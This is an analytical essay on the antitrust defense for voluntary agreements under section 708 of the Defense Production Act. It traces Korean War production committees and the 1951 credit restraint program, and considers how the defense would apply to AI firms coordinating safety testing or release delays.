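A company with a defense usually has to stay in the case long enough to prove it, whereas a company with immunity from suit can ask a judge to end the case at the outset. The judge would need evidence to decide whether the sponsor supervised the plan or whether a joint decision was within the plan's scope, so both sides would first collect documents and question executives. A disputed fact might have to go to trial, and the company would have to pay its lawyers even if it won.

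Toto and colleagues note that participants face joint and several liability, so a plaintiff who wins can collect the full award from any one of them. If an unlawful delay cost subscribers $100 million, trebling would make the award $300 million, and a single firm might have to pay all of it.

The difference was already a concern in the 1980s. The Analytic Sciences Corporation's *Options and Cost of Improving Industrial Responsiveness* (1985), a study for FEMA, warned that some companies might refuse to expose their officers and employees to even a limited risk of prosecution. But the history it recounts gives some reason to doubt that legal risk was the main obstacle, because interest in voluntary agreements had faded as the Korean War emergency eased, long before Congress replaced the immunity in 1975.

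Officials have added to the confusion by continuing to use the older language. Congress gave the relevant part of the 1991 act the heading "restoring antitrust immunity", and subsection (h)(9) still refers to "antitrust immunity". The FTC calls section 708 a "limited antitrust exemption". A defendant could cite these phrases to argue for an early dismissal, but would have difficulty getting around subsection (j), which makes the protection "available as a defense" and puts the burden on the defendant.

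No court appears to have applied section 708(j) in a published decision, and Toto and colleagues cited none in 2020. This is not evidence that the defense works, because it may only mean that there have been few agreements and that their participants gave others little reason to sue. An AI firm that relied on the defense could be the first to have a court interpret "actively supervised" or "within the scope," in a nationwide class action.

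### Claims that the defense does not cover

Subsection (j) has no effect on foreign competition law. Frontier AI firms sell their products in Europe, where the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for an illegal agreement with competitors. Approval by the US Attorney General would not bind the Commission. The firms would also struggle to argue that US law compelled them to cooperate, because joining a voluntary agreement is a choice. They would need separate assurances from foreign authorities, or an agreement limited to conduct those authorities already allow.

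Whether the defense covers consumer protection claims in the United States is more disputed. Toto and colleagues observe that class-action lawyers often add these claims to antitrust claims, along with unjust enrichment claims, which demand the return of money that a defendant had no right to keep. They concede that section 708 arguably covers neither, but they think courts should treat both as covered when plaintiffs use them as substitutes for an antitrust claim. They cite *Aggrenox*, a 2015 case about a drug patent settlement, in which a federal judge criticized plaintiffs for "stitching together a hodge-podge of state-law claims" to avoid an obstacle in antitrust law. They also argue that the DPA, as a federal statute, overrides state laws that interfere with it.

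The Congressional Research Service thinks the defense probably does not cover consumer protection claims. Congress included unfair methods of competition in its definition of the antitrust laws but left out unfair or deceptive practices, which are the usual subject of consumer protection law. In litigation over generic drug prices, a court also let state antitrust and consumer protection claims proceed together. The Service's narrower reading of the text is the better one. Toto and colleagues were writing for companies that would benefit from a broader reading.

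The dispute may matter less for some claims than for others. If subscribers allege that AI firms conspired to hold back their models, a court could reasonably call the state law "similar" to antitrust law even if its title mentions consumers. If they allege that a firm advertised rapid improvements after it had agreed to slow down, the firm would have no defense under section 708 because the complaint is about deception. It would also have no defense under that section against shareholders who say it misled them about its release schedule. A firm can reduce this risk by telling customers and investors about the agreement.

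Subsection (o), also added in 1991, provides a separate defense for breach of contract. A company can argue that the breach was "caused predominantly by action taken during an emergency" to carry out an approved agreement, but it must still do what it can to limit the other party's losses. Unlike the antitrust defense, this one does not cover negotiations, and it requires an emergency, which subsection (o) does not define. A threat finding that conditions "may pose" a danger might not qualify as one.

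An AI firm could therefore win an antitrust suit over a delayed model and still owe damages to a business customer to whom it had promised the model by June. Outside an emergency, its best protection would be a clause in the customer's contract that allows delays under a government-approved safety agreement.

### Before the invitation and after the end

The defense is not retroactive. It covers talks only if they are part of developing an agreement that the President initiated, so an official invitation in March does not protect a private meeting that executives held in January. The companies in *Buist* could not use a future voluntary agreement to defend anything they had agreed in September 2026.

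An agreement's own terms can narrow the period further. The Congressional Research Service noted that FEMA's 2020 draft agreement on medical supplies excluded anything a company did before it joined or after it withdrew. The draft also limited the defense to acts that a FEMA official oversaw and approved. A company that joined an AI agreement late would need to be careful about copying what participants were already doing.

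After termination, the defense does not cover any later "act or omission". The word "omission" matters for a coordinated pause because a firm pauses by not releasing something. Suppose three firms have agreed to withhold a model and the government cancels the agreement on Monday. If they continue to withhold it on Tuesday because of their earlier promises to one another, they have no defense for Tuesday. The Supreme Court has said that a continuing conspiracy is "in effect renewed during each day of its continuance."

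The firms do not have to release the model on Tuesday. Each can keep holding it back for its own reasons, but it should decide separately and record why, because a plaintiff will point out that nothing visible changed when the agreement ended.

### When officials encourage an agreement but do not approve it

The Court quoted the sentence about daily renewal from an earlier case in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co., Inc. et al* (1940), the leading authority on informal government encouragement. The defendants had received more such encouragement than AI firms have so far.

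By 1933 an oil glut had pushed wholesale gasoline prices below the cost of production. Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let the President approve industry codes and exempt compliance with them from antitrust law. The Secretary of the Interior, who administered the oil code, told an industry committee that its task was to "stabilize the oil industry upon a profitable basis." In 1934 the Secretary approved four programs in which large companies bought surplus gasoline from small refiners. That July he also wrote to Charles Arnott, a vice president of Socony-Vacuum, "requesting and authorizing" him to set up local committees to end price wars.

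Arnott did so, and federal officials worked closely with the committees. In early 1935 the companies devised another buying program. Each large company would choose one or more small refiners as its "dancing partner" and buy their surplus before it could push down market prices. The companies had no written contract, and nobody obtained approval under the 1933 act. The President's power to approve codes ended in June 1935, but the buying continued well into 1936. The government prosecuted the companies and several executives for fixing prices, and a jury convicted them.

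The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. Government employees may have "known of those programs and winked at them or tacitly approved them", but Congress had specified the method for obtaining immunity, and the Court wrote that "[n]one other would suffice." It did not matter that the program might have served the aims of the 1933 act. The Court added that even a valid approval would have expired with the act in June 1935.

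The case concerned a different statute, but its reasoning fits section 708 closely. Congress again set out a procedure, and section 708(a) expressly rules out any other protection under the DPA. An AI firm that relied on an informal phone call from a cabinet secretary would be in a weaker position than Arnott, who had a letter.

Officials can misstate the extent of this protection. According to the Analytic Sciences Corporation, the Justice Department complained during the Korean War that government representatives had wrongly told members of industry advisory committees that they were immune from antitrust prosecution. The Pentagon's "essentially collude" remark, which Breaking Defense reported, concerned formal voluntary agreements, so a supplier that relied on it without following the procedure for those agreements could get into serious legal trouble.

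Official encouragement has some practical value, because a department that asked companies to cooperate is unlikely to want them prosecuted for it. A company can get firmer assurance by asking the Justice Department's Antitrust Division for a business review, a written statement of whether the Division intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Toto and colleagues report that the Justice Department has never brought criminal charges against a party to a business review, and that judges have dismissed civil suits over conduct the review covered. They still consider a business review lesser relief than section 708.

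### Two firms agree on a release date

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce sponsors a voluntary agreement on AI security, and the government approves a plan of action under it. Before releasing a new model, each participant must test whether the model can help users break into computer networks. It must then send the results to the other participants and the Commerce Department. The plan does not address when anyone may release a model.

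In March, two firms test their new models, and both models do badly. The firms exchange the results as the plan requires. On a call the next day, their chief executives agree that neither firm will release its model before September 1. Subscribers later sue over both the exchange and the delay.

The firms have a good defense for the exchange because the plan specified it and the department received the same results. If the firms can also show that the department was reviewing participants' actions and that they followed the rules on meetings and records, the plaintiffs would have to prove that the firms shared the results for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

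The release date is much harder to defend. The plan does not specify it, so the firms would have to argue that it was "within the scope" of the plan because the tests were pointless unless someone acted on the results. This argument has some force, and would have more if the plan had called for participants to coordinate their response to a failed test. But the Attorney General approved an exchange of information after considering whether anything less harmful to competition would do, and nobody made that judgment about a joint release date. If a court let the firms add one themselves, they would avoid the necessity finding.

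Even if a Commerce official on the call had said that September sounded sensible, that would not help the firms. The sponsor can modify a plan only in writing, and this kind of encouragement failed to protect the oil companies.

Firms that lose the defense for the date should still keep it for the exchange, because subsection (j)(2) allows the defense "only if and to the extent that" the defendant shows its action was covered. The plaintiffs might still argue that the firms lost all protection by breaking the plan's terms, especially if the plan prohibited side agreements. They could also use the exchange as evidence that each firm knew the other had a reason to delay.

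The firms had two safer choices in March. Each could have looked at the results and decided on its own when to release its model, without seeking a promise from the other. If they needed a common date, they could have asked the sponsor to call a meeting to develop a second plan of action. The defense would have covered what they said about dates at that meeting, but they could not have safely acted on a shared date until the government approved the plan.

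## Arms production pools in the Korean War

The companies that joined the first voluntary agreements in 1951 had stronger protection than an AI firm could get today. President Truman signed the DPA on September 8, 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South, and the original section 708 gave participants immunity from the antitrust laws. Abrams (1952), in *Antitrust Laws in National Emergency*, reproduces the text. Samuel Abrams headed the legislation and clearance section of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Under subsection (b), the immunity had three conditions:

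- The President had approved a voluntary agreement to further the objectives of the DPA.
- The President had asked the company to act, or not to act, under that agreement.
- The President had found the conduct to be in the public interest "as contributing to the national defense".

As under the present section, the President could delegate these powers only to Senate-confirmed officials, who had to consult the antitrust agencies and get the Attorney General's approval. In 1950 officials had to do this only before asking a company to act, whereas now they must do it before talking to industry at all. The government published each request in the Federal Register unless publication would endanger national security.

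The 1950 text did not require a threat finding, a necessity finding, public meetings or transcripts. Its protection was narrower than the present defense in one respect, because it mentioned only federal law. It covered only what officials had formally requested, and Abrams cited *Socony-Vacuum* to warn companies against relying on anything less than a formal request.

### What Congress had learned from two world wars

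*The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) traces the act as a whole to the War Powers Acts of the Second World War. Section 708, however, was modeled on a 1942 law on small business that grew out of the government's earlier trouble with industry committees.

In the First World War, competing manufacturers shared orders, factories and trade secrets without any antitrust exemption. Hugh Johnson, who took part in that mobilization, wrote, "We did not repeal the Anti-Trust Acts. We simply ignored them." The *Socony-Vacuum* prosecution made ignoring them look reckless. According to the Analytic Sciences Corporation, Bernard Baruch, who had chaired the War Industries Board in the first war, warned in 1940 that the government would have to give its industry committees antitrust clearance if it wanted them to work quickly.

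At first the Attorney General promised not to prosecute companies for cooperation that the defense agencies had certified as necessary. In June 1942 Congress replaced the promise with a statute that let the chairman of the War Production Board confer immunity by certifying that a joint action served the war effort. The chairman had to consult the Attorney General, who could not veto the certification.

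The Army's Ordnance Corps used this protection extensively. It set up "integration committees" of manufacturers that produced the same military item. The carbine committee, for example, dealt with a shortage of alloy steel. Steel mills would not accept small orders, so some rifle makers had bought more steel than they needed while others had none. The committee combined the companies' orders, and each company got the amount it needed. The committee for a field howitzer shared out unfinished gun barrels among competing plants so that none had to shut down. By June 1943 the Army had 131 integration committees.

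The House Banking Committee relied on this experience in 1950. It wrote that voluntary cooperation by industry "can accomplish much to promote the national defense" if companies are protected from prosecution. It also worried that companies would keep the habits they formed under an agreement, and it amended the bill to make clear that the immunity would end when the act did.

Many in Congress also believed that mobilization for World War II had favored big business. During that war, Assistant Attorney General Tom Clark cited figures showing that 100 corporations produced 30% of the country's manufacturing output when the war program began and later held 70% of war and essential civilian contracts. Output and contracts are different measures, so the shift was probably smaller than these figures suggest, but they help explain why Congress gave the Attorney General a veto rather than copying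 the 1942 law. Senator John Bricker of Ohio, who proposed much of the final text, thought that consulting the FTC as well would be "needlessly encumbering". Congress kept the consultation requirement but did not give the FTC a veto.

### How the shell makers worked together

The Army formed new integration committees in 1951 for tanks, trucks, rockets, fuses and other equipment. One of the largest, for conventional artillery and mortar shells, had 82 original members. The committee for light tanks had six and the one for heavy tactical trucks had five.

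A manufacturer joined the committee when it won a military contract for the item, and under the original rules it lost its place when the contract ended. This kept out companies that had no part in the work, but it also meant that firms outside the defense program could not learn what those inside it were learning.

The Army's instructions gave all integration committees the same basic functions. Members exchanged information about production techniques, worked on shortages of materials and components, and recommended ways to use several companies' factories together. They also exchanged supplies and equipment, according to Abrams. A shell maker with surplus steel could therefore help keep a competitor's production line running.

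The government controlled the committees at several points. The Attorney General approved each committee's plan before officials asked any company to take part. A government official prepared the agenda, chaired the meetings and had full minutes kept. The companies could recommend that everyone adopt a particular process or share out a scarce part, but the armed forces made every final decision.

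Stanley Barnes, who ran the Antitrust Division in 1955, testified that the Justice Department accepted the mobilization agency's judgment on whether the Army needed a committee on shell production, and looked only for the form of agreement that would harm competition least. The present necessity finding is more demanding because it also covers whether an agreement is needed at all.

The Air Force called its equivalents production committees. The Analytic Sciences Corporation describes the one for the B-47 jet bomber. Boeing had designed the plane, but the Air Force wanted more than Boeing could build quickly, so it also gave contracts to Douglas and Lockheed. The Attorney General approved the committee on June 28, 1951, and the Defense Production Administrator then wrote asking the three companies to join.

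Each company sent one representative to Wichita, Kansas, where they worked full time in adjoining Air Force offices, and a colonel chaired the group. Boeing passed on engineering information, and the three companies worked together on design changes, tooling, schedules, spare parts and shortages. If the Air Force had given the colonel authority over a matter, his agreement made a decision binding on all three companies. Other recommendations became binding only when a higher federal authority approved them.

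The plan let the companies' engineers talk outside formal meetings and, in practice, visit one another's plants. Such informal contact would be hard to reconcile with the current rules on meetings. If AI firms wanted their safety researchers to work side by side, a sponsor would need a way to treat their daily conversations as an approved and supervised activity.

### How many agreements there were

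Toto and colleagues write that the government approved 30 voluntary agreements within a year of the DPA's enactment. The figure comes from a speech Attorney General J. Howard McGrath gave on November 27, 1951, more than fourteen months after Truman signed the act. The Justice Department told Congress that, as of October 8, 1951, 24 agreements had been approved and six were under consideration. The counts agree if McGrath included those six or had approved them by the time he spoke. The safer figure is 24 approved agreements in the first thirteen months.

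Those 24 consisted of eleven Army integration committees, five pools of small manufacturers, seven miscellaneous agreements and one classified agreement, which later turned out to belong to the US Information Agency. The Attorney General approved 77 agreements in all during the Korean War period.

Some of the agreements had purposes other than increasing production. Boston newspaper companies agreed to limit the copies they sent to newsstands so that less newsprint was wasted on unsold papers. Steel producers agreed to give the government a minimum period of notice before raising certain prices. Other agreements covered bank lending and foreign oil.

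The newspaper agreement is a small precedent for a coordinated pause, because competitors agreed to supply less than they otherwise would have. The comparison is limited because the newspapers were saving a scarce material by cutting waste, whereas AI firms would be withholding a product that customers wanted. Still, the agreement shows that the Attorney General did not read the original section 708 as a law only for making more weapons.

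Abrams wrote that when an agency could achieve its goal with a regulation or order, the Antitrust Division asked it to consider that option before turning to a voluntary agreement. An order often gave companies better protection, and it did not require competitors to agree with one another about how to run their businesses.

### The small-business pools

Section 708 also protected production pools, in which small manufacturers combined their money, machines and skills to bid for defense contracts that none of them could perform alone. Some pools combined companies that could handle different stages of production, while others combined makers of the same article so that they could offer a larger quantity. Abrams lists six pools that the government had approved by early 1952, including Omaha Industries, Peoria Consolidated Manufacturers and the Greater New York Manufacturers Pool.

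Supporters expected the pools to spread defense work more widely and bring idle factories into use. Congress created the Small Defense Plants Administration in 1951 to help small firms win contracts. The agency advised groups on organizing pools, helped them with their applications, and told military purchasing offices about each new pool.

The pools largely failed. By February 1956 the Attorney General had approved 29, and all but four had dissolved. He reported that they had "very little success in obtaining contracts". Immunity let small firms bid together, but purchasing officers still had no reason to choose them over a large company that could already do the job.

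Congress separately authorized small-business pools in the Small Business Act of 1953. That October an executive order, noted in the U.S. Code, put the Small Business Administration in charge of the pools already approved under section 708.

### Complaints about concentration and industry advisers

Congress had expected mobilization to help large companies at the expense of small ones, so subsection (e) of the original section 708 required the Attorney General to look for signs of this effect through surveys covering the whole DPA. Subsection (k) requires similar surveys today, but only for section 708.

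Abrams summarizes the first three reports. The first, in December 1950, covered dangers in eight areas, including voluntary agreements. The second, in April 1951, recommended a central plan for military purchasing, based on an inventory of the country's manufacturers, so that the government could spread contracts among more of them. The third, in December 1951, criticized unnecessarily large purchases for delivery within short periods and the use of scarce materials when adequate substitutes were available.

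These reports suggest that the Attorney General saw contract awards as a greater threat to competition than the agreements. That seems right, because the government expected to have about $54 billion available for military equipment and construction in fiscal year 1952. The integration committees could still reinforce the advantage of companies with contracts, since only those companies received the shared knowledge.

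The Attorney General had little power over the larger problem. Alcoa, Reynolds and Kaiser produced all of the country's primary aluminum when the government began to sponsor new capacity. In August 1951 the Attorney General urged the Secretary of the Interior to reserve the remaining 174,000 tons of that capacity for new producers, even at a higher price. The mobilization agencies had not adopted the Antitrust Division's recommendations when Abrams wrote. The Division could only advise on aluminum, whereas voluntary agreements needed the Attorney General's approval.

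Members of Congress objected more strongly to industry advisory committees, which operated under section 701 of the DPA and whose members had no immunity. The National Production Authority, which controlled the supply of many industrial materials, had 455 of these committees by September 30, 1951. They were supposed to advise officials on regulations and the allocation of materials, but some were making the decisions themselves.

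In March 1951 the Justice Department complained to the defense agencies that committees had met without a government chairman and that industry had called meetings and written the agendas. Later that year a House Judiciary subcommittee on monopoly power held hearings, and the department used what it learned to draw up a list of eighteen improper practices. Some committees had let trade associations change or delete parts of the minutes. Others had demanded information from companies in the name of the agency they advised.

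Representative Emanuel Celler of New York, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, made a broader case against such arrangements, telling business leaders in January 1951 that mobilization killed small companies and concentrated power in the largest ones. He also objected to executives who worked for the government without pay while still tied to their companies.

The recorded abuses mostly concerned the advisory committees, so they do not prove that the shell or bomber committees did anything wrong. But both kinds of committee depended on officials to run the meetings and make the decisions, and officials sometimes let the companies take over the advisory committees. The sponsor of an AI agreement would face a particular risk of this, because the firms know far more about their unreleased models than most officials do.

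### The defense of speed

The armed forces replied that cooperation saved time. In asking the Attorney General to keep the B-47 committee's immunity in force, the Air Force wrote, "We saved time when time was the decisive factor." It credited the committee with getting Douglas and Lockheed into production sooner and with making the three companies' parts interchangeable from the start. The companies also saved money on tooling because they needed one set of dies instead of three for many parts.

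The Analytic Sciences Corporation accepted that the committee had sped up the flow of technical information, but could not measure the benefit. It also thought the companies could have achieved most or all of the tooling savings without antitrust immunity, by using the same subcontractors. The praise came from the service that had asked for the committee, and there was no fourth manufacturer working alone to compare with the three that took part.

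The claim about speed is more credible than the claim about cost. Douglas and Lockheed had to build a Boeing bomber that was radically different from earlier ones, so direct access to Boeing's engineers must have helped. This argument applies fairly well to AI firms that want to teach one another how to test for a dangerous capability. It does not help firms that want to slow down, because the Air Force was defending cooperation that produced more bombers sooner.

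### The military limit of 1955 and its repeal

By 1955, two years after the fighting in Korea ended, the controls on prices and scarce materials had gone. Celler asked Congress to let the immunity lapse too. He accepted that an emergency could justify an exception to antitrust law, but pointed out that the Cold War might last for decades. "The Sherman Act should not be repealed by attrition", he testified. He said he could support an extension if Congress confined it to "military procurement items".

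Congress chose something close to that compromise in August 1955. A new agreement could now cover only exchanges between actual or prospective contractors relating to primarily military equipment that the Defense Department was buying. The contractors could share technical information, production techniques and patents, along with the materials, equipment and staff needed for production. A new agreement among Boston newspapers would not have qualified, and neither would an AI safety agreement unless it concerned military equipment that the Defense Department was buying.

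Older agreements could continue, but the Attorney General had to review them within ninety days and weigh their harm to competition against their value for defense. He could end any agreement whose harm was greater. Congress also required him to report at least every three months.

The program declined because weapons orders fell, not because of the new limit. By September 1955, 19 of the 47 approved agreements had already ended, not counting the small-business pools. Companies lost the contracts that made them eligible, including 62 of the 82 original members of the shell committee.

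In 1956 the Attorney General agreed to let many companies without current contracts back into the committees. He had earlier refused to admit such companies because he thought they would add to the risk of collusion without doing much for defense. He changed his mind because the Pentagon was now relying on idle factories that could resume production in a war, and their owners needed to keep up with new methods. But only three of the Army's 18 active committees had met in the previous quarter, and he questioned whether some of the committees were still contributing to national defense.

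Military planners were also shifting their focus from a long conventional war to a short nuclear one, in which there would be no time to expand production. The number of active agreements fell from 34 in 1952, again excluding the small-business pools, to four in 1970, with two more on standby.

One of the few new agreements under the 1955 limit covered the M-14 rifle. The Army formed a committee in August 1961 to help a third commercial manufacturer, TRW, which had never made rifles. The two existing commercial producers had fallen badly behind schedule but recovered before the committee began, so the committee did not cause their recovery. It did help TRW avoid the problems they had encountered. The Secretary of Defense ended the program in late 1963, which left the committee little time to do more.

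In December 1969, Congress repealed the 1955 provision restricting voluntary agreements to military equipment, along with a 1952 ban on credit agreements, because the Senate Banking Committee wanted the President to be able to use voluntary agreements to restrain lending. Repealing the military restriction also opened section 708 to other industries, although an agreement still had to further the objectives of the DPA.

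The amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that the 1969 act changed only subsections (b) and (f). The 1955 changes to subsections (d) and (e), which dealt with the withdrawal of the Attorney General's approval and with reports to Congress, appear to have stayed in place until Congress rewrote the section in 1975. The Analytic Sciences Corporation's statement that Congress also repealed the Attorney General's stronger powers of review by accident therefore seems overstated.

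The agencies made almost no use of their wider authority in the years after 1969. That authority matters more for AI firms, because Congress did not restore the military limit in 1975 or later. Under the current text, participants in a voluntary agreement do not have to be defense contractors or make anything the Pentagon buys.

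## Lenders agree to lend less, 1951 to 1952

Most of the Korean War agreements helped companies produce more, but the Voluntary Credit Restraint Program asked competing banks, insurers and other lenders to refuse loans unless they served defense or some other essential need. It ran for about fourteen months from March 1951. It is a closer parallel to a coordinated pause by AI firms than the Boston newsprint agreement is, because the lenders agreed to sell less of their own product.

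### Why the Federal Reserve needed the lenders

After North Korea invaded the South, American households and businesses rushed to buy goods and borrowed heavily to do it. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Thirty-Eighth Annual Report* (1952), commercial banks increased their credit to borrowers other than the federal government by $11 billion in the nine months before April 1951. The report's figures imply that prices of basic commodities peaked in February 1951 at roughly 50% above their level just before the invasion.

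A central bank normally fights inflation by making money scarcer and more expensive for banks. The Federal Reserve could not easily do that, because it was supporting the price of government bonds. A bank that wanted more money to lend could sell bonds to the Federal Reserve at a nearly fixed price, and each sale added money to the banking system.

In August 1950, a month before the DPA became law, the Federal Reserve and other bank supervisors asked lenders to restrict their lending, according to *Recent Monetary and Credit Developments*, an article in the Federal Reserve's bulletin. Each lender could respond on its own, but lenders could not safely agree with one another on which customers to refuse until Section 708 allowed it.

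A subcommittee on voluntary credit restraint met at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on January 15, 1951, according to the papers of the bank's president (Sproul 1951). On February 26, President Truman asked four senior officials to study ways to restrain private credit, including voluntary limits on lending. He also asked that nobody try to change interest rates in the meantime (Truman Library 1951). But on March 4 the Treasury and the Federal Reserve announced an accord that led to the end of the bond support. The lending program began five days later, so two policies that could each slow lending started in the same week.

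### The program's basis in the 1950 act

The *Defense Production Act of 1950* gave the program a firm legal basis. Section 401 listed preventing inflation among the purposes that would "promote the national defense". Section 402 let the President pursue those purposes through voluntary agreements under section 708, and authorized price ceilings where voluntary action was not enough. Section 708 named "financing" among the interests the President could consult, and its immunity covered any "act or omission to act", which included declining to make a loan.

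Truman delegated the power over financing to the Federal Reserve Board the day after he signed the act. In April, Powell (1951), the Board member who chaired the program, described how the program began. At the Board's request, a group of investment bankers, commercial bankers and insurance executives wrote a draft. The Board consulted the FTC, and the Attorney General approved the program on March 9 "with certain changes". The Board then wrote to about 90,000 lenders asking them to take part. In October, Powell (1951) described the aim as using the "collective horse sense" of lenders to avoid government regimentation of credit.

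The immunity did not entirely reassure the participants. Powell told Congress in *Statement of Oliver S. Powell* (1952) that the industry leaders who helped plan the program feared overstepping the antitrust laws. They went ahead because they considered this "a businessman's risk".

### How a lender decided on a doubtful loan

The program's standards favored loans for essential production and distribution. They discouraged loans that merely transferred ownership of existing assets, financed speculation in property or commodities, or increased production of nonessential goods. For example, a bank could lend to a factory making aircraft parts, but was supposed to refuse a trader who wanted to buy copper and wait for the price to rise.

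Many applications were less clear than these. One critic said of the program's general wording that "You could drive a truck through it anywhere." The national committee, which the Board appointed, responded with six bulletins on particular kinds of borrowing:

- business inventories
- business investment in plant and equipment
- state and local government borrowing
- real estate
- international financing
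- loans on securities

The national committee first met on March 14 and 15, 1951, with members from commercial banks, investment banks and life insurance companies. In May the Federal Reserve Board added two representatives from savings banks and two from savings and loan associations, according to its *Statement of Voluntary Credit Restraint Committee* (1951). The national committee appointed 43 regional committees, with a separate group for each type of institution.

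A lender that was unsure about an application could ask a regional committee whether the loan was consistent with the program. If the committee was unsure too, it could pass the case to the national committee. The committees gave only opinions, and the lender still decided whether to make the loan. The regional committees sent their minutes to the national office, which later circulated digests of their opinions so that other lenders could see how the standards applied.

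State and local bonds needed a different procedure. Investment firms usually competed for these bonds by submitting sealed bids on a fixed day, so having every bidder ask for an opinion on the same bond made little sense. Charles E. Wilson, the head of the Office of Defense Mobilization, therefore wrote to governors, mayors and finance officers asking them to submit their borrowing plans themselves. Powell reported that a very high percentage did. In December 1951 the board of the Municipal Finance Officers Association endorsed the program's principles.

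### Guarding against collusion

Powell told Congress it would be simple to say that nobody should expect collusion in a program that required lenders to turn down profitable business. That would have been a weak argument, because cartel members also turn down sales to earn more on the rest. If all lenders hold back, borrowers compete for fewer loans and interest rates rise. Federal Reserve member banks earned a somewhat higher average return on their loans in 1951, but the end of bond support could explain this without collusion. The banks' net profits fell by about 3% after higher taxes and losses.

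Powell also described the program's supervision. A Board member prepared the national committee's agenda, and the Board's general counsel was the alternate chairman. Federal Reserve representatives belonged to all but one of the regional committees. A Board official reviewed each opinion on an individual loan once it reached the national committee. The public could inspect the files, and the Attorney General's staff had done so. Powell said these precautions had made the program somewhat less efficient.

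The program still left much to the participants. The Analytic Sciences Corporation reports that the Attorney General required a government representative to make the final decision on any action under a voluntary agreement. In the credit program, committees made up largely of lenders gave the opinions, and individual lenders acted on them. This was easier to defend than an arrangement in which the participants had promised to obey, because the opinions bound nobody.

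The program's aims also grew. By March 1952 the Treasury had asked the national committee to help it finance the federal deficit, and the committee had pledged to urge postponing less essential borrowing that might compete with Treasury securities. Powell called this an application of the existing principles to a new problem. The pledge also meant that lenders were using an antitrust exemption to steer investors' money toward the government that had granted the exemption.

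In the same testimony, Powell complained that a federal public housing program would require $800 million of municipal borrowing that year. The committee considered such borrowing undesirable except for essential defense housing. The following month, at Truman's request, the credit restraint program stopped covering state and local governments. It was awkward for a committee of private lenders to judge whether a city should build public housing, even if its views on inflation were sensible.

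### Did the program reduce lending?

According to Powell, about 60,000 lenders were "in one way or another concerned with" the program by March 1952, though this does not show how many changed their decisions. By then, the regional committees had reviewed about $4.3 billion of loans and securities and found $456 million, roughly a tenth, inconsistent with the program. Powell thought the lender or other inquirer probably followed the committee's opinion in most of those cases.

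These figures may understate the effect because they omit borrowers who gave up after talking to their bankers and companies whose directors dropped a project before applying. Powell said it was impossible to measure the credits that had "died in embryo". He knew of individual banks that had refused or postponed nonessential loans worth $7 million, $10 million and $27 million. He did not know how many of those borrowers had found the money elsewhere.

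Lending slowed soon after the program began. Commercial bank credit to borrowers other than the federal government grew by $4 billion from April to December 1951, compared with $11 billion in the previous nine months. Bank loans to businesses rose by $1.8 billion in the first quarter, when they normally fall slightly, and hardly changed in the second.

The broader figures are less favorable to the program. The Federal Reserve Board's *Thirty-Ninth Annual Report* (1953) gives the yearly growth of the main types of credit and capital, in billions of dollars:

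| Type | 1950 | 1951 | 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loans to business | 4.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Corporate securities | 3.7 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| State and local government debt | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Real estate mortgages | 10.0 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Consumer credit | 3.7 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| All major types, including some not listed here | 25.3 | 22.9 | 31.6 |

Total credit grew by $2.4 billion less in 1951 than in 1950, and consumer credit alone grew by $3 billion less. A separate, compulsory rule, Regulation W, set minimum down payments and maximum repayment periods for consumer installment credit. The other types of credit together grew slightly more than in 1950. The voluntary program clearly did not reduce borrowing of every type, but these figures do not prove that it failed, because it was supposed to let defense lending grow and the 1951 figures include more than two months before it started.

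The 1952 figures also make it hard to credit the program with much. Growth in bank loans to business halved that year, but the program operated for less than five months of it, and some companies were selling securities to pay off their bank loans. Consumer installment credit, by contrast, rose by about a quarter between the end of April, shortly before the Board suspended Regulation W, and the end of the year. That compulsory rule may have restrained borrowers more than the voluntary program did, though consumer spending also picked up that spring.

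The Federal Reserve Board attributed most of the slowdown to causes other than the voluntary program, which it described as a supplement to its other measures. It had raised the reserves that banks had to hold by about $2 billion in January and February 1951. The accord then made lenders less willing to sell government bonds to raise money for loans. Taxes rose, the government imposed price and wage controls, and the military situation in Korea improved. Businesses had also bought so much inventory that they had less reason to borrow for more.

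Commodity prices peaked the month before the program began, which also weakens the case that it stopped the inflation. Powell noted that loans at larger banks fell by about $400 million in the first two months of 1952, after rising by $900 million in the same months of 1951. But early 1951 was the height of the buying rush, so lending would probably have fallen even without the program.

Economists disagreed about whether to fight inflation by restricting particular kinds of loan or by making all credit scarcer. Schreft describes both views in *Credit Controls* (1990), a history published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. In January 1951, 400 economists wrote to a senator in favor of selective controls on borrowing by consumers, property buyers and investors in securities, which they called a "first line of defense against inflation". A majority of a congressional subcommittee later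 concluded that the selective controls of 1948 to 1951 had allocated credit inefficiently. The majority was criticizing the compulsory consumer rules, but a similar objection applies to the voluntary program, whose committees had to guess which businesses the economy needed most.

The program probably stopped or delayed some loans and shifted some credit toward defense, but the accord and the end of the buying rush probably did more to slow lending. Nobody can separate the effects precisely because so much changed within a few weeks.

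### The 1952 bar and its repeal

The Board discontinued the program on May 12, 1952, and put its committees on standby. The Federal Reserve Bulletin (1952) explained that private demand for bank credit had weakened and that the supply of goods was in better balance with purchases.

Congress then prevented a restart with amendments of June 30, 1952, that barred anyone from approving or carrying out a voluntary agreement "for the control of credit" under section 708. The 1955 limit to military equipment added a second obstacle.

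*Public Law 91-151* removed both obstacles on December 23, 1969. It also created a compulsory alternative, the Credit Control Act, which let the President authorize the Federal Reserve to control "any or all extensions of credit". Schreft explains that the Senate's bill had provided for voluntary agreements like those of the Korean War. The final law included both approaches to give the President the widest choice of ways to fight inflation. President Nixon signed it because he wanted its unrelated power over interest rates on savings, but he called the credit provisions "unnecessary and undesirable". President Carter used the compulsory power in 1980, the only time anyone did.

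### What the precedent is worth today

The program shows that, in 1951, the Attorney General and the Federal Reserve Board read section 708 as protecting an agreement among competitors to limit supply. The text gave good support for that reading. Congress apparently read the section the same way in 1952, when it forbade credit agreements under it, because the ban would have been unnecessary if the section had not allowed them. Congress did not forbid other agreements to limit supply. This is strong evidence of what the 1950 statute meant, although it is not a court ruling.

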